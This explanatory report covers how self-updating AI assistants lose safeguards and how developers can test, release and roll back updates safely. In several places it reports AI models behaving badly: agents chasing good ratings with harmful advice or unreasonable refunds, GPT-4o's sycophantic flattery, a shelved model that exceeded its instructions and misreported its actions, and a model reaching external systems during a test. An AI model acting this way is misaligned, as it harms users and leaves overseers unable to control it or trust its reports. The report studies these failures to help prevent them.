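No single λ gives the owner what she wants, because the penalty applies equally to old safeguards and old mistakes. She has to decide which behaviours to protect and which to retire. The developers can then relabel or remove the stored cases that reflect retired behaviour, and apply the penalty only to the rest. The version numbers on labelled cases make this much easier.

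Chen and colleagues distinguish alignment forgetting, in which a good behaviour fades, from alignment conflict, in which two current norms are incompatible. They note that most methods address only forgetting. They suggest keeping safety rules in frozen layers of the model and training other preferences in small add-on modules called adapters. This is promising, but it doesn't guarantee that the safety rules will hold, because an adapter can drastically change a model's behaviour even if every original weight stays the same.

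### A year of nightly lessons

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained such adapters every night in 127 runs, some of which simulated a full year. Each day, a small language model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge then chose which attempts to learn from, and at night the system trained the adapter on them while replaying others chosen recently. Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the model's score was its average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 tasks it never trained on.

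The first experiment compared several judges, with up to five runs each:

| Who chose the lessons | Information used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal judge | The true outcome | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule | The user's stated verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase, plus the user's words | 23.1 |
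| Nobody (no training) | None | 14.2 |

The models that judged themselves improved quickly at first, averaging 55 after a week without the user's words and 45 with them, but then lost most of the gain. In year-long runs, models that judged themselves with the user's words peaked at about 52 around day 6 and fell back to their starting level of 15 by day 14. They averaged 5 at the end of the year, and three of the five scored 0. A single run that learned from true outcomes ended at 61. Three alternative adapter designs meant to protect earlier learning didn't prevent the decline.

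Kongsilp next built a separate model to read users' reactions. It stayed frozen, so the model in training couldn't alter its own judge. It went through three versions:

| Version | How it learned to read reactions | Simulated users | Scores on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From satisfaction labels in one set of real chats | Plain-spoken | Four runs at 34 to 59, one at 6 |
| 2 | From a larger model's labels for many kinds of task | Often polite or vague | Two runs at 55 and 57, three at 0 to 3 |
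| 3 | From new labels that first ask whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result | Often polite or vague | Four runs at 53 to 60, one at 0 |

Version 2 failed because it counted politeness as approval. In one case, the model bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt the highest score. Each of the three collapsed runs had learned from one to three such cases on the first night.

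Version 3 misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Kongsilp designed version 3 after seeing version 2 fail with the same simulated users, and its labelling guide included an example almost identical to one of those failures. Version 3 was also stricter and recognised fewer genuine approvals, so the model learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the judge had access to the true outcome.

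The four successful runs with version 3 then slowly lost their gains. Their scores fell from between 53 and 60 on day 14 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, about the same as those of models that judged themselves. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons probably don't explain the decline. The shortage of lessons may have contributed, but some earlier runs had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests testing this by limiting the ideal judge to two lessons a day.

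The reader did much worse in τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service where customers can't see whether the agent has changed their booking. There, 80% of the lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The reader had interpreted the thanks correctly, but the customers didn't know anything was wrong. In three 30-day runs, the larger of the two models tested went from solving 23% of the test tasks to solving 4%.

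The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 13% in this setting, even though it learned from true outcomes and every lesson was correct. Nearly three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for it. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on phone support, which its training did not include. The tests were small and had no untrained comparison, but the pattern suggests that developers should balance lessons across tasks rather than simply collect successes.

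### How a few bad lessons multiply

Across 97 of the 14-day shop runs, models usually ended with lower scores when failures made up a larger share of their lessons (rank correlation −0.81). The relationship is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures. The first night gives a clearer comparison, since every model started at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 runs ended below 28, and the model in that run never accepted a lesson.

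A judge can look fairly accurate and still let in many failures. If a share s of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share a of the successes and f of the failures, then the share of lessons that are failures is

$$\frac{(1-s)f}{sa+(1-s)f}$$

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts succeed, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 27 successes and 14 failures, so 34% of the lessons the model learns from are failures. If learning from them cuts the model's success rate to 15%, 56% of the lessons the same judge accepts in the next batch will be failures.

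Accepting every success would lower the share of failures among the judge's lessons only from 34% to 32%, while accepting just 2% of failures would lower it to 5%. The judge should therefore ignore doubtful cases, even if it also misses many good ones. Its errors matter less when the system is capable, because if the system succeeds 90% of the time, only about 2% of the first judge's lessons are failures. But the share could return to 34% on an unfamiliar kind of claim that the system usually gets wrong.

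Kongsilp's models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and all the users were simulated. In WebShop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase instead of browsing until time ran out, and a collapse meant they had stopped buying. The experiments show how repeated lessons can destroy a skill, but they didn't measure whether safety rules survived.

A small share of flawed training data can also worsen the behavior of larger models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) mixed flawed medical answers into clean training data for four models with 27 to 235 billion parameters. When 1% of the data was flawed, two of the models became roughly 30 and 24 percentage points more likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Part of this increase may come from the clean data, because the study compared these models with their versions before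 any fine-tuning.

### When good ratings fill an agent's memory

An agent that stores lessons in a memory can lose its safeguards even if its model is not retrained. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) calls harmful changes in self-improving agents "misevolution". In one experiment, a coding agent summarised strategies from its past work and read them before new tasks. This memory cut its refusal rate for harmful code requests from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the rate at which such requests succeeded from 0.6% to 20.6%.

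They also gave leading models a history of past cases with users' ratings, followed by a new request. In one case, the history linked reassurance with good ratings, and the agent advised someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the company. Without the history, none of the models did so.

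The change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's behaviour was stable until around the sixtieth, so charting it up to then would not have predicted the change. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then adopted the rule that refunds lead to good ratings.

In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested 11 newer models on 40 cases in four fields. Averaged across the models, the rates of unsafe responses were:

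| Field | No memory | Memory of well-rated cases | Same memory, plus a warning in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition, so the effect isn't inevitable. The other ten models responded unsafely in at least 90% of the customer-service cases. In sales, the warning helped some models a great deal but made two others worse. Each field had only ten cases, and the researchers designed them to reveal the problem, so these figures don't estimate how often it occurs in real use.

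Memories of harmless tasks can have a similar, smaller effect. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents collected experience only from such tasks, yet all seven models then carried out more harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that isn't swayed by good ratings in one test can evidently still become less cautious in another.

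Zhao and colleagues also tested whether longer prompts were the cause. When agents kept adding to their memory, GPT-4o's rate reached 51%, compared with 38% when equally long instructions replaced the memories. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe. Most of the memories described how to complete a task, which probably made the agents more inclined to act than to refuse. Adding examples of refusals helped, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

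### Protecting safeguards over many updates

Lost safeguards are hard to restore. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model additional safety training, its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Telling agents to treat memories as references instead of rules cut the rate of unsafe, ratings-driven responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. It is better to detect the loss before the next update builds on it, and the shop could do so as follows.

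1. Keep a permanent regression suite, a set of tests that every new version must pass. It should cover each fixed limit and every serious past failure, along with honest claims that the assistant must not refuse. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such tests whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. The shop should add changes to the memory. The tests should look for broken rules, such as weaker refusals, and allow different wording. In a trial with text classifiers, *Alteron* (2026) found 16 regressions by reusing a fixed test set across versions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

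2. Check how the assistant reaches its answer. Yi, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Regression-Test*, attached tests to each of an agent's stored skills. The tests covered the result, the steps taken and known mistakes to avoid. A search skill might return good results after an update even though it has stopped removing duplicates, and only a test of its steps would reveal this before a search with many duplicates. Accuracy on earlier tasks was 8.3 to 11.4 points higher with the tests, at a cost of 0.8 to 1.5 points on new ones. For the refund assistant, a test could confirm that it checked the order before paying.

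3. Change the tests only when the goal changes. If version 2 of the goal requires a different decision, the owner should retire the old test and record why. Nobody should rewrite a test because an update fails it. When Yi and colleagues let tests depend on the proposed update, 24% of the versions that passed had regressed, compared with 9% when the tests stayed fixed. Automatic replacement is risky too. By the end of one experiment, only 78% of the behaviours protected at the start still had a test, but keeping the most critical tests raised this to 91%.

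4. Replay old cases in every round of training. The shop should choose claims that employees have checked, include each type of claim and each safeguard, and leave out any that reflect a retired goal. A month dominated by glassware claims shouldn't produce a training set that contains little else.

5. Review the memory and let entries expire. Each entry should record the case it came from, the verified outcome and a date after which the assistant stops using it unless an employee renews it. Staff should look especially hard at lessons that link payments with good ratings. The assistant should retrieve only a few entries at a time, including some examples of justified refusals, and the shop should run the regression suite with the memory switched on and off.

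6. Return to a trusted version periodically. If each monthly update may weaken a safeguard by one point, the assistant can lose 12 points in a year without ever failing a comparison with its predecessor. The shop should therefore also compare each version with the best earlier result on every safeguard. Once or twice a year, it could start again from a version that passed a thorough audit, retrain it on checked cases that follow the current goal, and restore only the memories that employees have approved. If the rebuilt assistant handles new claims as well as the live one and keeps the safeguards better, the shop should use it.

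These steps protect only what the tests cover. Yi and colleagues show that if every covered task keeps its original result, the average loss on old tasks is at most the share the tests don't cover. Their tests covered between 71% and 89% of old tasks, so in the worst case an update could pass and still break 11% to 29% of them. Separate tests for each skill can also miss problems that appear only when several skills change together. The shop should test complete claims from the first message to the payment, and add a new test whenever an audit finds a failure the existing tests missed.

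## Approving, releasing and reversing an update

A retrained refund assistant that passes every regression test may still fail in a way that nobody thought to test. The shop should therefore introduce it to customers gradually and keep a way back at every step. A cautious release has six stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Software runs the candidate on stored cases with known answers | Lost skills and broken rules | Anything the tests don't cover |
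| Shadow run | The candidate decides live claims, but customers see only the current version's decisions | Surprising decisions on today's claims, crashes and slow replies | Customers' reactions, and mistakes that both versions make |
| Expert use | Employees talk to the candidate and try to trip it up | Odd behaviour that has no test yet | How common the behaviour is |
| Small A/B test | A few customers, chosen at random, get the candidate | Common changes in what customers do | Rare or late harm, and harm that customers enjoy |
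| Gradual release | The candidate's share of customers rises in steps | Rarer harm, and strain on employees | Harm that takes longer to appear than a step lasts |
| Rollback | The shop restores the old version if something goes wrong | Whether the update caused the problem, if it then disappears | Harm already done |

During a shadow run, the candidate reads each live claim and records what it would have done, with its payment tool switched off. Suppose the candidate and the current version disagree on whether to pay 120 of 2,000 claims. Employees can compare the two versions' accuracy by checking only those 120. If the candidate was right on 75 and the current version on the other 45, the candidate is more accurate by 30 claims in 2,000, or 1.5 percentage points. Employees should still read the 45 claims the candidate got wrong, in case any of its decisions would have broken a fixed limit.

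A shadow run can't show how a customer would have responded when the candidate's reply differs from the current version's. If the candidate would have asked for a second photo but the current version paid at once, nobody learns whether the customer would have sent the photo or given up.

Gradual release works only if each step lasts long enough to produce results. The shop's fastest useful signal is repeat contact within a week, so the shop might send the candidate 1% of claims, then 10%, then 50%, and wait more than a week each time. If it raised the share every day, the candidate would be handling all claims before the first results came in.

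### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had most of these stages in place when it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a bad update can pass review.

The company had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To prepare an update, staff often test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

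Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply loses 2 points on the main reward and gains 3 on the ratings reward. If w is the weight on ratings and 1 − w is the weight on the main reward, flattery earns

$$-2(1-w)+3w=5w-2$$

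which is positive only if w is above 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.2 and each of three changes raises it by 0.08. Any one of them brings it to 0.28, where flattery still loses points. All three bring it to 0.44, and training begins to favour flattery.

The model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas such as maths, coding and chat. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly concerned malicious users. It used tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts) more to track progress than to stop a release. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

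Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The rollout begins |
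| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear, and late that night OpenAI edits the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | A full rollback begins, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

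The A/B test was a weak check partly because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the replies were good. The rollout took about a day, which was too fast to limit the damage from a problem that took about three days to become clear. If OpenAI had kept the update at 5% of users for those three days, most people might never have received it, though complaints from a smaller group might have taken longer to attract attention.

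OpenAI doesn't list a shadow run among its checks. A shadow run could have produced replies from the old and new versions to the same messages, but someone would still have had to compare them for flattery.

When its testers felt uneasy about the update, OpenAI could have delayed the launch until somebody had turned the unease into a test. For example, the testers could have written a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong, then counted how often each version agreed. This would be more practical than blocking every update that makes testers uneasy. OpenAI doesn't report how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so such a rule might stop many good ones.

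OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to experts' experience of using the model, let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

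### A model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests had shown the model might exceed its instructions and misreport its own actions. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

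An inaccurate account of one's own actions is close to deception. In early 2025, OpenAI mostly measured deception without letting it block a launch. The decision is therefore consistent with what the company promised after the GPT-4o episode. It is only one case, though, and the public is less likely to hear about models that a company released despite its testers' doubts.

Approval just before release can also come too late. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. If an agent can act on other systems, someone needs to approve what it will be able to reach before the first test, as well as approving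 its release. For the refund assistant, this first approval could be as simple as checking that the payment tool is off during the shadow run.

### How much harm a clean test can hide

Suppose employees check 3,000 independent cases and find no serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the test rules out only those rates that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is

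$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

When the number of cases n is large, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A shop with 50,000 claims a year could pass this test and still seriously harm about 50 customers a year.

The limit is higher if the cases aren't independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases came from 300 customers with ten conversations each, and whether harm occurs depends mostly on the customer. The test then gives little more information than 300 independent cases would, and the limit is close to 1%. Reviewers may also miss some of the harm. If they recognise only half of it and find none in 3,000 independent cases, the limit is 0.2%.

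An A/B test has a further weakness, which is that its averages can hide harm to a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, as in the experiment where a chatbot learned to target such users, a test that gives 5,000 people the new version will include about 100 of them. Suppose another 5,000 people use the old version, and the results are:

| Group | People with the new version | Satisfied with the old version | Satisfied with the new version |
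|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 4,900 | 80% | 83% |
| Total | 5,000 | 80% | 82.3% |

The overall gain of 2.3 points is unlikely to be due to chance, so a team that looked only at the average would release the update. If the team knows which users are vulnerable, the 30-point fall among them is also obvious. A 10-point fall would be much harder to confirm, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the team would need about 14,500 users in each group, including 290 vulnerable ones.

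Even then, satisfaction may be the wrong thing to measure. The vulnerable users in that experiment liked the harmful replies, so their scores could rise along with everyone else's.

Rarer harm may not appear in the test. If an update seriously harms 1% of vulnerable users, a test with 100 of them has a 37% chance of including nobody who is seriously harmed. At the same rates, the update would seriously harm 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

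A larger test is more likely to reveal this kind of harm, but it also exposes more people to it. Developers can first look for it offline, by having experts or other models play vulnerable users. When the harm is serious, they shouldn't wait for a statistically significant difference before acting. For example, if the new assistant refuses even one legally required refund that the old one would have paid, the shop should stop the release until staff understand why.

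### Preparing to go back

A rollback is quick only if the shop has prepared for it. Staff should store the old model together with its instructions, memory and settings, since nobody has tested the old model with new instructions. They should also practise the switch. OpenAI could edit GPT-4o's instructions in one night, but it took about a day to restore the previous version without causing new problems. During a rollback, the shop can send every claim to employees.

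The shop should decide before the release what will trigger a rollback, such as a confirmed drift alarm or a set number of wrongful refusals. Reversing an update should also be easier than approving one. The owner and the service manager might both have to approve a release, while any employee on duty could reverse it. An unnecessary rollback leaves the shop with a slightly worse assistant for a few days, but customers could lose their refunds if staff have to spend a day looking for the owner.

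Restoring the old version of the assistant doesn't undo what the new one did. Staff need to reopen the claims the new version refused, delete the lessons it wrote in the assistant's memory, and keep its unchecked decisions out of the next training set. They should also check which goal the old version was trained for. If the shop has since moved to version 2 of its goal, an assistant trained for version 1 will put speed first again. The label on each stored assistant should therefore include the version of the goal it was trained for.

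### Approving a range of changes in advance

Approving every update separately can take a long time, especially if a regulator has to do it. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device.

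The final guidance on such plans for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. A plan should have three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.

- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, and sets the criteria that a new version must meet.

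- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the device's label must also disclose the plan and describe the changes made under it.

The FDA gives more detail in the December 2024 edition of the guidance. The manufacturer should state how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the changes, and whether every device will get the same changes. It should keep its test data away from the people developing the model. It should also compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If a version fails because of the planned change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out.

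One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan for this software allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the share of real emergencies it detects stays within a set margin of the original's. A retrained model that meets both conditions can go into use without a new application. In another scenario, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer would need a new application to market the software for this purpose, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

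In general, the manufacturer has to apply again in any of these cases:

- It wants to make a significant change that isn't in the plan.

- The change is in the plan, but the manufacturer hasn't followed the agreed methods or met the agreed criteria.

- It wants to change the plan itself.

If the manufacturer departs from the plan anyway, the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order.

The shop's owner could approve a much simpler plan of this kind instead of reviewing every edit:

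| Planned change | Limit | When it needs fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording replies | The assistant passes every test of the fixed limits | The new wording asks customers for more evidence |
| Retraining on checked claims | Wrongful refusals stay within 1 point of the last fully audited version | The assistant will handle a new kind of claim |
| Temporary fraud rules | The rules can only send claims to employees, and they expire after 30 days | A rule would refuse claims by itself |

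A plan guards only against the failures its limits cover. The GPT-4o update could have met a plan's limits on maths scores, user ratings and criminal misuse, because none of these would have detected flattery. The owner should add a limit whenever an audit or a complaint reveals a new kind of failure.

### European rules on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act has a rule about feedback loops in "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The rule probably covers a model that ranks job applicants but not a refund assistant.

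Article 15(4) of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*) applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that possibly biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. For example, a hiring model that learns only from the people it recommends could keep rejecting good applicants.

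The rule sets no threshold for how much influence is too much. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if its developers retrain and re-release it every quarter. Periodic retraining can create the same feedback loop as continuous learning, so it would be sensible for those developers to assume that the rule applies.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must follow a written plan, but it can be proportionate to the risks. Unlike an FDA plan, this plan doesn't define in advance which updates are acceptable. The monitoring may reveal unforeseen harm, but usually only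 after someone has suffered it.

Neither article has much practical effect yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. The general start date had been 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the hiring model, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 72 requires providers to check that they are meeting these duties, so they will have little to check until the duties apply. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, so some providers could have only three months to use it before their duties begin.

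### Can review keep up with updates every few hours?

Cursor can release a new version of its coding model about every five hours, or nearly five times a day. People can't study every version at that speed, and automated tests still need people to investigate failures. If each version has to pass 50 independent tests, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless versions will fail at least one test. Staff would have to investigate roughly two false alarms a day and might soon start to ignore the alarms.

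Some faults also take longer than five hours to notice. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, even with hundreds of millions of users. In that time, a five-hour cycle would release another 14 versions, and users' reactions to the faulty version could have influenced the training of all 14. Restoring the previous version wouldn't help, because it would probably be faulty too.

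Evidence also accumulates slowly. A shop that audits 100 claims a week needs 30 weeks to check 3,000. If it releases a new assistant every week, those claims come from 30 different versions, and a clean result doesn't show that the current version's error rate is at most 0.1%. The shop can rely on the older results only if it has good reason to think the later updates changed very little.

The FDA's *Predetermined change control plans*, a set of guiding principles, acknowledges that regulatory expectations may not keep up with the rapid pace of development. The agency is willing to consider plans in which software updates a device automatically, even continuously, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates. It warns that automatic updates add complexity and will judge each plan by the device's risks and benefits.

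Review can probably keep up with rapid updates if people approve the limits and software enforces them on every version. People would still need to compare the live system regularly with the last version they audited and read the conversations where the two differ most. If they found a serious problem, they would restore the audited version. A team that audited every week would lose at most about a week of improvements.

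This arrangement is safe only for changes whose harm would show up before the next review. The shop could update the assistant's wording every day, but it should change its policy on when to trust a customer no faster than it can measure whether honest customers stay.
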